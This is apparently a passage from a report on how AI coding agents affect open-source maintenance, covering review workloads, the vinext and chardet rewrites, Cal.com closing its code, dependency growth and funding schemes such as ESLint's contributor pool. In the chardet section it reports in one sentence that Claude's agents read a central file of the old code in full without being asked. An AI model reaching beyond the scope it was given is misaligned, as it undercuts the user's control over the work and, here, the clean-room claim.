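| Reviewing other people's changes | Longer reviews, and more of them | Not overall |
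| Coordinating | Less for maintainers with AI, more for whole projects | Not for whole projects |
| Repairing later faults | Conflicting results on how often agents' code needs repair | Unclear |
| Publishing releases | More releases, but nobody timed the work | Perhaps a little |

The best recent evidence on code review comes from companies. Chen and Stratton, whose data run to March 2026, found that AI agents increased pull requests by 23% and made reviews longer. The number of tasks the firms completed did not clearly rise, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Open-source maintainers may do worse than these firms because they can't order contributors to check their work before review, although they are freer to refuse contributions.

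Tunc's study and de Icaza's experience with SwiftTerm suggest that AI can help with individual reviews, but neither shows that review takes less time in total.

The amount of review also depends on which agent people use. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 9,428 pull requests that agents had opened in 489 popular Python projects by November 2025. Projects accepted 90% of the pull requests from Codex but 38% of those from Devin. At those rates, a maintainer would have to review about 111 pull requests from Codex, or 265 from Devin, to get 100 acceptable changes. Part of this difference may come from the tasks people gave each agent, or from how carefully they checked its work before submitting it.

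Mazloomzadeh and colleagues then compared 2,275 accepted pull requests from agents with the same number from people. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as the human ones, or slightly less likely. This result seems to conflict with Barnett's finding that agents' pull requests were more likely to need a later fix. But the two studies covered different projects and measured different things, and the agents in the Python projects mostly did repetitive, well-defined work, where mistakes are less likely. Both studies also looked only at code that maintainers had accepted. If the low bug rate is the result of careful review, maintainers spent time to achieve it.

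Demirer and colleagues estimate that developers who use every kind of AI tool, including agents that work unattended, publish 30% more releases. Somebody has to prepare each release, so the increase suggests that AI also saves some time at this stage, unless the developers worked longer hours.

In Hoffmann and colleagues' sample, coding made up 44% of the average maintainer's activity and project management 37%. If a maintainer's time divides the same way, the 18% saving in coding time estimated for METR's returning developers would cut her total work by about 8%. Halving her coding time would cut it by 22%, and even an agent that did all the coding and took none of her time would cut it by only 44%. If other people's use of agents increased her project management work by about a fifth, that would cancel out the 8% saving.

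## Next.js, chardet and Cal.com: rebuilding a project instead of using it

AI has reduced the work of writing code much more than the rest of the work of maintenance, so anyone unhappy with an open-source project can now have agents write a replacement. In February 2026 Cloudflare did this with Next.js, a popular web framework. A week later the maintainer of the Python library chardet replaced his own project's code in the same way and changed its licence. In April the scheduling company Cal.com closed its source code, citing a different danger from AI.

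### A web framework in under a week

Next.js is a free framework for building websites, developed by the hosting company Vercel. Cloudflare also hosts websites, but it had trouble running ones built with Next.js, which relies on its own build tools. Cloudflare and other hosts had put a lot of work into OpenNext, a program that adapts Next.js output to run elsewhere, but new versions of Next.js kept causing unexpected problems for OpenNext.

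On 24 February Cloudflare published vinext, a replacement for Next.js, after an earlier attempt there had failed. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner describes how he directed the work. Anthropic's Claude wrote almost every line, and the project took less than a week and about $1,100 in Claude fees. Websites written for Next.js are supposed to run on vinext unchanged, and it covered 94% of the Next.js 16 interface, meaning the functions and settings that developers' own code relies on. The $1,100 doesn't include the time Faulkner spent planning the design and regularly correcting the AI when its output didn't match how Next.js behaves.

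Faulkner doesn't think every project would go this well. He credits four things: thorough documentation, a large set of public tests, a model that could handle so much code, and Vite, an open-source build tool that already did much of the hard work. He thinks the rebuild would have gone much less well if any one of them had been missing.

Bleasel reports that Vercel responded by saying it had found seven security vulnerabilities in vinext within a week. The security firm Hacktron found 24, including one that leaked sessions, the records a website uses to remember who has logged in. Malte Ubl of Vercel also pointed out that Next.js's licence would have allowed Cloudflare to fork it. But a fork would have come with the build tools that Cloudflare was trying to get away from.

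Maintaining vinext has taken much longer than writing it. Six days after the release, Ecosyste.ms' *vinext* (2026) listed 61 open issues. The first beta came about 20 weeks after the announcement, according to *Cloudflare’s vinext project reaches beta 1*, and still couldn't build static pages in advance as Next.js does. By the end of October, vinext had reached version 1.0, and Cloudflare recommended it as the default way to run Next.js sites on its platform. Bleasel notes that agents now track the development version of Next.js every day. The agents may make this part of the upkeep cheap, but vinext still depends on Vercel's developers to decide what the framework should do next.

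It also depends on Vite. Cloudflare has since taken on VoidZero, the company that develops Vite, and says it is committing engineers to the project. Many other frameworks use Vite, so this isn't only a cost of the rebuild. But Cloudflare replaced one shared project by relying more heavily on another, which it now helps to fund.

### What an agent can learn from tests

The day after Cloudflare's announcement, Willison (2026) wrote in *tldraw issue* about a proposal from the drawing-tool project tldraw to move its tests into a private repository. The worry was that somebody could use an agent to rebuild tldraw from its tests.

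A test pairs an input with the result the program must give. The small date library from the start of this report might have these three:

| Input | Required result |
|---|---|
| "3 March 2025" | 2025-03-03 |
| "03/04/25", with the day first | 2025-04-03 |
| "We set out at noon" | No date found |

The first test shows what the library is for. The third checks that the library doesn't mistake English words for Portuguese month names, which a manual would probably leave out. An agent that has the tests can write code, run the tests, see which ones fail and try again, without asking anyone what the library should do. A few thousand such tests amount to a specification that a computer can check code against, and they include much of what the maintainers learned from years of bug reports.

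Faulkner worked this way, using tests his team had ported directly from Next.js. In October the developer Theo Browne had agents translate the compiler for the programming language TypeScript from Go to Rust. Bleasel reports that the translation passes nearly all of the conformance tests, which check that a compiler follows the language's rules.

However, tests only cover what somebody thought to check. Cloudflare released vinext with more than 2,000 tests, and it still leaked sessions.

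Steve Ruiz, tldraw's founder, soon explained that the proposal to move the tests was "more of a joke". He said the move would slow his team down, and that tldraw's value lay in its ability to keep making good product decisions. The project had also filed a more obvious joke, a request to translate the source code into Traditional Chinese to make it harder for agents to copy.

The programmer who writes the blog jmmv.dev thinks keeping tests secret would make it harder for agent-made copies to keep up with the original, but calls secret tests awkward to manage and contrary to the principles of free software. They would also add to a maintainer's work, since outsiders could no longer run them on their changes before submitting them. tldraw had already stopped accepting code from outsiders, so it would have lost less than most projects by hiding its tests.

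### chardet: a rewrite to change the licence

Licensing was one of the main reasons for rewriting chardet, though it had been no obstacle for Cloudflare. Chardet is a Python library that guesses which character encoding a file uses, so that a program can turn the bytes into the right letters. It gets more than 130 million downloads a month. Mark Pilgrim published it in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft licence that lets any program use the library but requires changed versions of the library to stay under the LGPL. Pilgrim left the public internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has maintained chardet since 2012. In 2015 the licence kept it out of Python's standard library, the collection of packages that comes with the language.

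In early March 2026 Blanchard released version 7, which Claude had written in five days from his specifications. It kept the same name and, by his measurements, was 41 times as fast. He put it under the MIT licence, which allows people to use the code in closed-source products.

Within two days Pilgrim reappeared to object. Willison (2026) quotes both sides in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation*. Pilgrim wrote that the maintainers had "no such right", because the LGPL covers modified versions. He argued that calling the new version a complete rewrite made no difference, since its makers had "ample exposure" to the original code.

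He was comparing the rewrite with a clean-room implementation, the method Compaq used in 1982 to copy the basic control software of IBM's personal computer. One team studied the original and described what it did. A second team, which had never seen the original, wrote a new program from that description. Copyright protects the way a program is written but not the job it does, so a program made this way is safe from most claims of copying.

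Blanchard admits that his rewrite only approximated this. He had worked on the old code for more than a decade, and Claude could describe most of its design from training data, with some mistakes. Claude's agents also read one of the old version's central files in full, though he hadn't asked them to. They did so after the new detection code was finished, and Blanchard had written 510 of that file's 567 lines himself.

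He argues in his defence that separating teams is only a means of avoiding copying, and that the result shows he avoided it. He used JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores formatting and the names used in the code, to compare versions.

| Versions compared | Average similarity | Highest similarity |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5.1 and 5.2 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 5.2 and 6.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0 and 7.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |

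The average similarity is a poor guide, as the middle row shows. Version 6 still contained the old detection code, and Blanchard regards that version as derived from the original, but he had added so much other material that the average fell to 3.3%. The highest similarity is more informative, and it also fell sharply in version 7.

Even so, a low score can't prove independence. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, points out that a translation of chardet into another programming language would also score low, and most people would still call it a derived work. The design is better evidence for Blanchard, because a translation would have kept the old one. The old versions ran dozens of detectors side by side, each keeping its own running score, while version 7 puts the text through 12 steps that gradually rule out encodings.

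Two specialists in open-source licensing favour Blanchard. Richard Fontana, who helped write the current version of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the new code to use it, since nobody had identified protected material from the old code in the new. Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks this analysis is probably right. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends copyleft, was more cautious, announcing a long investigation and advising anyone using chardet commercially to call a lawyer. No court had ruled by the end of October.

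*Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* (2026) adds that if machine-written code has no copyright owner, the MIT licence on it may be meaningless. This hardly affects Blanchard, who later switched to 0BSD, a licence that places no conditions on users. It would matter to someone who wanted to put AI-written code under copyleft, because enforcing copyleft requires a copyright. If courts decided that such code has no owner, agents would make it easier to move a project out of copyleft than into it.

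Many critics objected mostly to the name. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argues that chardet's value lies in a name people have trusted for years, and that the name wasn't Blanchard's to relicense. Blanchard agrees that a new name would have avoided most of the anger, but says far fewer people would have got the improvements. Meeker suggests that Blanchard may effectively control the name anyway after all his work on chardet. Both sides assume that users trusted the project more than any particular version of its code.

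Keeping that trust still took maintenance. The chardet release notes list later fixes to the new version, which had mistaken some plain text containing "++" for a rare encoding, added a half-second delay at startup and changed the names of some encodings without notice. The rewrite had taken five days, but Blanchard said some of the compatibility faults took weeks to fix.

### Cal.com: closing the source

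Cal.com sells scheduling software and for five years was a well-known open-source alternative to Calendly. On 14 April 2026 it stopped publishing its main code. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet gives security as the only reason. He writes that finding a way into a program used to take a skilled attacker a lot of time, but anyone can now have an AI scan public code systematically, so publishing it is "like giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". The company kept a version called Cal.diy open under the MIT licence, without features such as team scheduling.

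The forum-software company Discourse (2026) argued that closing the code was the wrong response. A website already sends much of its code to every visitor's browser, and AI tools can probe a running service without seeing the rest. Discourse therefore held that closing the source barely hinders attackers but shuts out customers, contributors and researchers who might have found a flaw first. It had just fixed 50 security problems in one monthly release after scanning its own code with AI. It put the cost of a full scan at about $2,000 at list price, or around $50 on a subscription.

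Cheap scans don't clearly favour either company. If Cal.com can scan its private code for $2,000, it has less need of outsiders. But Pumfleet complains that every scanning service finds different flaws, which is a good reason to have more people check the code. Discourse says 13 years of public code have not made it less secure, though for most of those years AI could not scan code this way.

Cal.com's own account also weakens its case a little. Pumfleet says the company had rewritten important parts of its live service, including how users log in. It's FOSS notes that the public code already differed from what Cal.com was running, so attackers were reading partly outdated code.

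Discourse suspects that business pressures mattered more, such as competitors who host a copy of the product at half the price. It offers no evidence from inside Cal.com and doesn't accuse the company of bad faith. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that attracts users with a cheaper, open version of a familiar product is especially vulnerable to someone else using AI agents to build another one. Whatever the motive was, closing the source also makes that harder.

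Few companies seem to be following Cal.com in closing their code. Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of commercial open-source companies. Most had not changed their strategy because of AI, and those that had were nearly twice as likely to open more of their main product as to close it.

### When a replacement is worth it

These cases show that a replacement can be quick to write. Whether it saves money depends mostly on the work that follows. Suppose a company wants its own version of an open-source component. Writing it used to take 220 working days, about a year for one programmer, and agents cut that to five. Maintaining it takes half a day a week for three years, or 78 days. The last two columns show what would happen if maintenance also took less time.

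| Days of work over three years | Before agents | Writing gets cheap | Upkeep also halves | Upkeep falls by 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Writing | 220 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Upkeep | 78 | 78 | 39 | 8 |
| Total | 298 | 83 | 44 | 13 |

Cheap writing reduces the total from 298 days to 83, and upkeep makes up 94% of what remains.

The company also has to compare this with the work of using the shared component, since somebody has to install new versions and check that nothing breaks. If that takes six days a year, or 18 over the whole period, a private version used to take 280 more days than the shared one and now takes 65 more. It would take less work only if its upkeep fell below 13 days, a drop of more than 83%. None of the experiments on maintainers found savings close to that, though most of them tested older tools.

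Rebuilding may already make sense for a company that needs only a small part of the component. If it rebuilds a fifth of the features, and the work of writing and maintaining them shrinks in proportion, the private version takes about 17 days, slightly less than using the shared one. Large replacements mostly don't make sense unless the company gains something besides the saved work, as Cloudflare does when more Next.js sites move to its servers.

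### More code and more dependencies

If writing small replacements is now worthwhile, we would expect programmers to ask agents for minor functions instead of adding a package for each. Faulkner expects a similar change on a larger scale. He argues that people built many layers of software because they couldn't keep a whole system in their heads, and that AI doesn't need all of those layers.

The available figures mostly suggest that AI coding tools have so far led projects to use more outside packages, not fewer. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) describes a survey of 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. Of the organisations and projects they represented, 60% said that AI coding tools had increased the number of outside packages in their code, and 16% said the tools had reduced it. The article's author runs ActiveState,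 a software security company that sponsored the research. The answers are impressions rather than counts, so they don't show how many packages anyone added or removed.

Black Duck, which audits companies' software for security and licensing problems, found in its 2026 report that the average number of open-source components in a codebase (all the code of one product) rose by 30% in a year. Black Duck links the growth to AI tools, but the increase doesn't prove that they caused it, and the company sells help with the resulting risks.

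The same report contains a hint of substitution. The average number of files per codebase rose by 74% while the number of components rose by 30%, so there were about 25% fewer components for each file. This is a crude measure, because files vary in size and agents may simply split code into more of them. But programmers may be adding more packages in total while also writing more of each product themselves, which would explain how both sides could be partly right.

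Download counts are less helpful for judging whether people are rebuilding projects instead of using them. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* counted 9.8 trillion downloads from four large package registries in 2025 and concluded that people were reusing more software, more often, but warned that automated and repeated downloads inflate the total. Koren and colleagues' experiment with AI-built websites can't settle the question either, because the researchers told the models to install packages.

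Every added package creates work for its users as well as its maintainers. In OpenSSF's survey, 83% of practitioners were concerned about the extra work of keeping up with many updates, and only 44% felt prepared for it. The most common reason for delaying a security fix was the fear of breaking something. This work could eventually push more companies to write small parts themselves, but they would then have to write all the fixes for those parts too.

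### What remains of copyleft's bargaining power

The fourth assumption was that rebuilding a maintained project takes more work than using it. This is still true for most outsiders and most sizeable projects, though by a much smaller margin than before. It is no longer true for people who need only a small part of a project, or for people like Blanchard who will be doing the maintenance anyway. Replacing chardet's code took him five days and some weeks of repairs, but it didn't give him a second project to look after, because he already maintained chardet in his spare time. A stranger who made the same replacement would have taken on years of extra work.

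The smaller margin also weakens copyleft. A company that wants to put changed copyleft code into a closed product can try to buy an exception from the copyright holders instead of writing its own version. It has no reason to pay more for the exception than the extra cost of having its own version rather than using the shared one. In the example above, that limit falls from 280 days of work to 65, of which 60 are extra upkeep, so the copyright holders lose about three-quarters of their bargaining power. The risk of a lawsuit raises the limit, at least until a court decides a case like chardet's.

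Meeker reaches a similar conclusion from legal practice. She calls copyleft "moribund", but says its slow decline began before AI. She doubts that many companies will rewrite software just to escape a licence, because maintaining a fork is almost always harder and more expensive than complying. Brauner (2026), in *LLM based rewrites*, asked whether anyone was watching this issue on behalf of the Linux kernel, which is also under a copyleft licence. The kernel is probably among the safest projects, since a company with a private rewrite would have to keep up with everyone working on Linux.

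Copyleft still applies to anyone who starts from the original code, which for most people remains easier than a rewrite. This is why the blogger at jmmv.dev, who preferred permissive licences for years, is now considering the AGPL, a strict form of copyleft that also covers software people use over a network. He argues that with agents, anyone can take a project, add popular features and attract its users with hardly any effort. Under the AGPL, they would have to share those changes. The original maintainer could then use the new code but, he notes, would first have to find the time to review it.

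## Who could pay for maintenance: schemes tried and proposed

Somebody usually has to pay for the time it takes to review code. For about five years, the team behind ESLint, a free program that checks JavaScript code for likely mistakes, also paid outside contributors. The team stopped paying them on 13 November 2026 because it could no longer tell which contributions people had made themselves. Other sources of money avoid that problem, but most favour projects that are already well known.

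### ESLint's contributor pool

ESLint set aside $1,000 a month for outside contributors under the plan in its *Paying contributors, sponsoring projects, and more* (2022). At the end of each month, its steering committee awarded at least $100 to everyone who had made a non-trivial contribution, which could be code, documentation or help for other users. Nobody had to apply. The pool later became 10% of the project's monthly income. ESLint's creator, Nicholas Zakas, gives the yearly payments in the project's *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026).

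| Year | Paid to outsiders |
|---|---:|
| 2022 | $7,900 |
| 2023 | $4,500 |
| 2024 | $14,100 |
| 2025 | $24,680 |

Most first-time contributors had never heard of the pool, so it can't have attracted them. But Zakas writes that it encouraged people to come back, and that some eventually joined the team.

More AI-generated pull requests began to arrive in 2025, and the team chose not to pay for them. Zakas was happy to have the code, but someone who tells an agent to fix a bug hasn't spent much time learning how ESLint works. The team asked contributors to disclose AI use, but some didn't, so it tried to identify them itself, which got harder as the models improved. Other people began searching the monthly payment reports for suspects, accusing contributors in public and privately warning Zakas about particular accounts. By November AI-generated pull requests dominated the project, and the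 team was tired of investigating them. Zakas says the rising expense had nothing to do with the decision. He named no replacement for the pool.

Investigating a small payment can easily cost nearly as much as the payment itself. If a committee member who earns $80 an hour spends ten minutes approving a $100 award, the check costs about $13. If she needs an hour to decide whether a person wrote the code, it costs $80.

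The pool paid for code partly as a sign that the contributor was getting to know the project. Once an agent could produce the code, the payment no longer reliably rewarded that. Payments to strangers for security reports had a similar problem. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) describes several restrictions on outsiders, including curl's decision to end its bounty. GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026).

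### Paying for code, judgement or availability

ESLint pays its own team by the hour. Its published rates are $80 for reviewers and steering committee members and $50 for committers, the other people who can change the code. All work for the project counts, including sorting bug reports and attending meetings. ESLint did not offer outsiders the same terms because they could too easily exaggerate their hours.

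The pool paid outsiders for useful contributions, mostly code. A reviewer who bills by the hour, by contrast, earns the same whether she rejects a bad change or accepts a good one, so the project is paying for her judgement. Hourly pay depends on trust, and AI agents complicate it because someone can leave one running while doing something else.

Maintainers also need to be available when something breaks, even if most weeks are quiet. ESLint's *A year of paying contributors* (2020) describes two attempts to pay for this. The project paid steering committee members a small monthly stipend regardless of their hours, which worked well alongside their hourly pay. It also hired Kai Cataldo, a longtime maintainer, for 20 hours a week at $5,000 a month, and later for ten hours at $2,500. He gave up the role because he couldn't find enough other part-time work to make a living. Small amounts of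 availability are hard to buy because someone who has promised half of every week to one project is less useful to other employers.

Even a very popular project may not be able to afford more. ESLint (2026) reports that its weekly downloads rose by 65% during 2025, while its income rose by 9%, to $204,452. That income came to $69 per million downloads. The project spent $170,966 on maintenance and development, about seven times as much as on the pool. At $50 to $80 an hour, $170,966 would buy 2,100 to 3,400 hours of work, or one to two full-time jobs. The project drew on its reserves to cover a loss of about $58,000.

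### How much money there is

| Money for open source | Amount | Period |
|---|---:|---|
| Contributions from organisations, mostly staff time | About $7.7 billion | Per year, 2024 estimate |
| Linux Foundation's income | $292 million | 2024 |
| GitHub Sponsors | Over $100 million | Total since 2019 |
| Apache Software Foundation's income | $2.4 million | 2024 |

These amounts overlap, since a company's payment to a foundation is also a contribution from an organisation.

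The largest estimate is extrapolated from a survey of 501 organisations, reported in *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report* (Boysel, Nagle and colleagues, 2024). *Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024* (Carter and Woodward, 2024) puts the respondents' own contributions at $1.7 billion a year, which the researchers scaled up to the whole of open source. According to the *Opinionated summary of the 2024 Open Source Software Funding Report*, the organisations reported their own figures and already cared about open source. Many didn't keep good records, and only 38% knew the specifics of what they contributed.

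Work by employees and contractors makes up about 86% of the total. This work can include judgement as well as code, as it does at the Linux kernel. But employers choose what their staff work on, and only 6% of respondents called comprehensive security audits a priority. Of the $162 million that respondents paid out, contractors received 57%, foundations and projects 37%, and maintainers 4%, or about $6.5 million. Some of the money for projects presumably reaches maintainers later.

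Agents will also make staff time a worse measure of help, just as they make it a worse measure of in-house software in the national accounts. If an employee sends twice as many fixes in the same time, the measured contribution stays the same, but maintainers have twice as many fixes to review.

GitHub Sponsors lets people and companies pay maintainers directly. According to GitHub's *$100 million for open source*, more than 70,000 maintainers and organisations have received a total of $100 million through it, which works out at roughly $1,400 each over seven years. The amounts vary widely, and many recipients joined late. Payments are growing, and the latest $10 million took five months, a rate of $24 million a year. GitHub also advertises a total of more than $130 million, but that includes other programmes and investments in start-ups.

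One foundation's income is about 120 times the other's. Zorz takes the figures from a paper for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. The paper gives Apache as an example of reliance on volunteers and sponsorship. Foundations also spend money on events, legal work and servers, so their incomes don't show what maintainers earn. But they do show how little funding depends on the software's importance. In January 2026 Tailwind's sponsors were paying almost $200,000 a month, which over a year would match Apache's 2024 income.

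Sponsors also get different things for their money, such as a board seat in one project and a logo in another (Robertson, 2026, *What does open source sponsorship buy*). ESLint says that $500 a month puts a company's logo on the front page of the project's website and on its GitHub page. The AI code-review company CodeRabbit became a sponsor at $1,000 a month (ESLint, 2026). A sponsor that wants to support a tool it needs may not care how many people see its logo, but one that wants publicity will get less of it if AI agents read those pages instead of people.

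### Sharing AI revenue by package use

Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies could measure which packages their models use and share revenue with the maintainers, which they call the "Spotify model". Whitacre had earlier proposed something similar, a charge for open source on the invoices of large cloud companies. After discussing it with a couple of them, he was convinced that it would be hard to get the necessary coordination and will.

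Such a scheme would let projects earn money from users who don't visit their websites. This could bring the reward from AI-mediated users closer to the 84% threshold in the formal model, but the money has to reach the right projects.

Suppose an AI company has $19,000 a month to share among three packages. Its customers build 1,000 programs, of which 600 use a web framework, 300 use a date library, and 100 use only a ten-line helper that tidies up text. The framework and the date library also install the helper, so it gets 1,000 downloads. The three packages total 1,900 downloads, so each download earns $10.

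Now suppose one company's automated tests reinstall the date library and the helper 950 extra times each. That adds 1,900 downloads, and each download then earns only $5.

| Package | Divided by downloads | After the automated tests | Divided by direct choices |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Web framework | $6,000 | $3,000 | $11,400 |
| Date library | $3,000 | $6,250 | $5,700 |
| Text helper | $10,000 | $9,750 | $1,900 |

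The helper gets more than half the pool at first, though it needs almost no maintenance. The automated tests then halve the framework's income, even though just as many people use it.

Counting only direct choices, as in the last column, solves both problems here but misses important packages that programmers never choose themselves. One is xz, a compression tool that many systems install automatically. In 2024, somebody who had gained the trust of its overworked maintainer hid a backdoor in it. Chiang stresses that the malicious version came from an account the project already trusted. A scheme based on direct choices would have paid xz very little, even though the project needed another trustworthy person to review changes.

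As a compromise, each package could pass on part of its income. If the framework and the date library gave 20% of their payments to the helper, the helper would receive $5,320. Somebody still has to choose the percentage, and download counts don't measure how much work a dependency needs. ESLint decides by hand, and in 2025 it gave $16,500, about 8% of its income, to 11 recipients, including dependencies and related projects.

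Maintainers could also manipulate the count. If the date library's author split it into four packages that always install together, her share under the original rule would rise from $3,000 to about $8,100. Others could run download scripts. A scheme called tea, which rewarded open-source packages with cryptocurrency, has already attracted this kind of abuse. In November 2025 Amazon's security researchers reported finding more than 150,000 junk packages on npm that people had created to earn its tokens. The AI company would also have a conflict of interest, since it would recommend packages and pay for their use, and could save money by having its models write more code themselves.

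Some existing schemes don't rely on public download counts. Tidelift sells companies a subscription and pays the projects they use, while thanks.dev collects donations for the projects that donors depend on. Tidelift's payments to ESLint fell by 16% in 2025, while ESLint's downloads rose by 65%. Payments from thanks.dev rose from $4,234 to $11,338, including money that ESLint forgot to withdraw before the end of the year. Together, the two sources made up about an eighth of ESLint's income. Such schemes can work, but a project receives money only for its use by companies that subscribe or people who donate.

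### Public money

The German government has paid for work on open source since 2022 through what is now the Sovereign Tech Agency. The agency looks for widely used software that needs support, including packages that few programmers choose directly. It then signs contracts for specific work, such as adding tests or improving security. In its first two years it committed more than €20 million to about 60 projects. It later added a fellowship that pays maintainers for continuing work, which comes closer to paying them to be available.

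Taxes deal with free riding by making everyone contribute. Whitacre calls the German fund the best example of this approach and quotes Mitchell Hashimoto, who doubts that payments can reach an acceptable level "unless it is forced, taxed". However, countries can also free ride on each other, since German taxpayers pay for code that everybody uses. Germany can still justify a small programme if its own benefits are large enough, but other governments then have less reason to start one.

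Nobody can increase a payment from the agency by running a download script. But maintainers have to persuade its staff, which favours people who write good proposals. Contracts for specific tasks also favour work that is easy to describe in advance, such as writing a new set of tests by June, over work that isn't, such as deciding which pull requests to reject. The money also depends on government budgets.

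### Pledges and endowments

Companies that join the Open Source Pledge promise to pay maintainers at least $2,000 a year for each developer they employ, and to publish what they paid. Sentry, which sells error-tracking software and helped start the pledge, raised its yearly budget for open-source funding from $750,000 to $1 million in 2026, according to *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers* (Miricioiu, 2026). Linuxiac's *Sentry Pledges $1 Million to Open Source Maintainers* (2026) lists the recipients as maintainers, foundations and critical dependencies.

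The pledge relies on public reputation instead of a legal obligation. This seems to suit companies that sell to programmers, because programmers may notice and approve. A supermarket chain also runs plenty of open-source software, but its customers are unlikely to ask about it. Companies also choose the recipients, so they can favour projects whose maintainers they know or hope to hire.

An endowment invests its donations and spends only the returns. At a spending rate of 4%, a fund needs $3.75 million to pay one maintainer $150,000 a year indefinitely. Sentry's $1 million would produce $40,000 a year. Endowments are therefore slow to build, but they are well suited to paying for availability because the income continues after the donors lose interest. Whitacre considers both the pledge and a new Open Source Endowment promising, and discloses that he is directly involved in both.

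Neither guarantees that the money goes to the right projects. An endowment's committee has to decide which projects matter, and if it relies on download counts, it reproduces the distortions of revenue sharing.

### Grants and free tools from AI companies

AI companies have concentrated their funding on security, where their own tools have added to maintainers' work. In March 2026 Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave a total of $12.5 million (Linux Foundation, 2026). Two of the foundation's security programmes, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, manage the money. Alpha-Omega had already made more than 70 grants, worth over $20 million in total. According to AWS, these have paid for full-time security engineers, audits and better release tools.

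The Linux kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman said in the same announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". He wanted maintainers to get practical help sorting the reports. The $12.5 million donation would also employ only about 60 engineers for one year, at $200,000 each.

Much of the other support comes as free use of AI. For Project Glasswing, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source organisations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. The credits were for the whole project, including partners such as Apple and JPMorgan Chase, not only for open-source maintainers. Credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value. They help maintainers scan or repair code but do not provide income.

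The Apache Software Foundation received $1.5 million of the donations, equal to 63% of its 2024 income. It used the money to start a Responsible AI initiative, which has a goal of $10 million and will last at least three years. FOSS Force's *Apache Spins Anthropic’s $1.5M Into ‘Responsible AI’ Initiative* (2026) objects that Apache first presented the donation as support for infrastructure such as build systems and security processes. The two purposes may overlap, since the initiative also covers security. But an organisation with so little other income has a strong reason to choose projects that appeal to large donors.

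Results are easier to find for GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, which combines money with training and tools. daily.dev's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* reports that 138 projects issued 191 CVEs, resolved more than 600 leaked secrets (such as passwords left in code) and prevented over 250 more leaks. Users of those projects are probably safer. These numbers don't measure whether maintainers had less work afterwards. A programme that reports CVEs as a success also has a reason to look for more of them.

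Checking AI findings before sending them is a better way to save maintainers time. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, about 16 each. If a maintainer would have needed half an hour to dismiss each discarded finding, the pilot saved 500 hours of work for every 1,000 discarded. The companies donated some of the checking that curl's maintainers usually have to do themselves.

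### AI companies as employers

AI companies can also hire the maintainers. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that it was buying Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on Bun, so a fault in Bun can break one of the company's main products. In March 2026 OpenAI announced a deal to buy Astral, which makes the Python tools uv and Ruff. Astral's staff would join the team behind OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Both companies said the tools would remain open source.

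Employing maintainers is the most complete way for companies to pay for maintenance, since salaries cover code, judgement and availability. It also avoids much of the free-rider problem, because a company whose product would fail without the work has little reason to wait for somebody else to do it.

Acquisitions fund a few projects that an AI company considers important, and the company decides what their maintainers do. It may prioritize features its agent needs or move people to other products. The licence lets outsiders fork the code, but they would have to find new maintainers. Acquisitions also give programmers a reason to build tools that AI companies might buy, which won't necessarily be the tools that most need maintenance.

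### Income that doesn't depend on visitors

The table shows which of these sources are usage-independent, meaning that the money doesn't depend on how users reach a project.

| Source of income | Usage-independent? | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship in return for a logo | Partly | Fewer people see the logo |
| AI revenue shared by package use | No, but it needs no visits | Models choose other packages |
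| Public contracts and fellowships | Yes | Budget cuts |
| Company pledges | Yes | A change of management |
| Endowments | Yes | Poor investments |
| Security grants | Yes | Donors move on to another problem |
| Salaries from an owner | Yes | The owner no longer needs the tool |
| Enterprise support | Mostly | Customers upgrade or leave |

Enterprise support can bring in money even after a project's own team stops maintaining a version. ESLint's team stopped maintaining version 8 in October 2024, but people still downloaded it more than 26 million times a week at the end of 2025. The OpenJS Foundation's *Never-Ending Support for Deprecated Versions of ESLint* explains that HeroDevs sells security updates for it. Customers pay to avoid upgrading, as they do with curl's older versions.

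Few of these schemes would help the maintainer of the small date library. If it gets a million downloads a year and earns as much per download as ESLint, she would receive $69 a year. The library is too minor for a government to consider critical, and no AI company is likely to buy it. If it needs three hours of work a month, paying her $80 an hour would cost $2,880 a year. That isn't much for its users as a group, but arranging a separate grant for every such library could cost almost as much as the work.

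A fund could instead hire one full-time maintainer to look after many small libraries, about 50 if each takes three hours a month. The maintainer would know each library less well than its author does, and an urgent fault in one would delay work on the others. But the maintainer would have a steady salary and be available when someone reported a fault.
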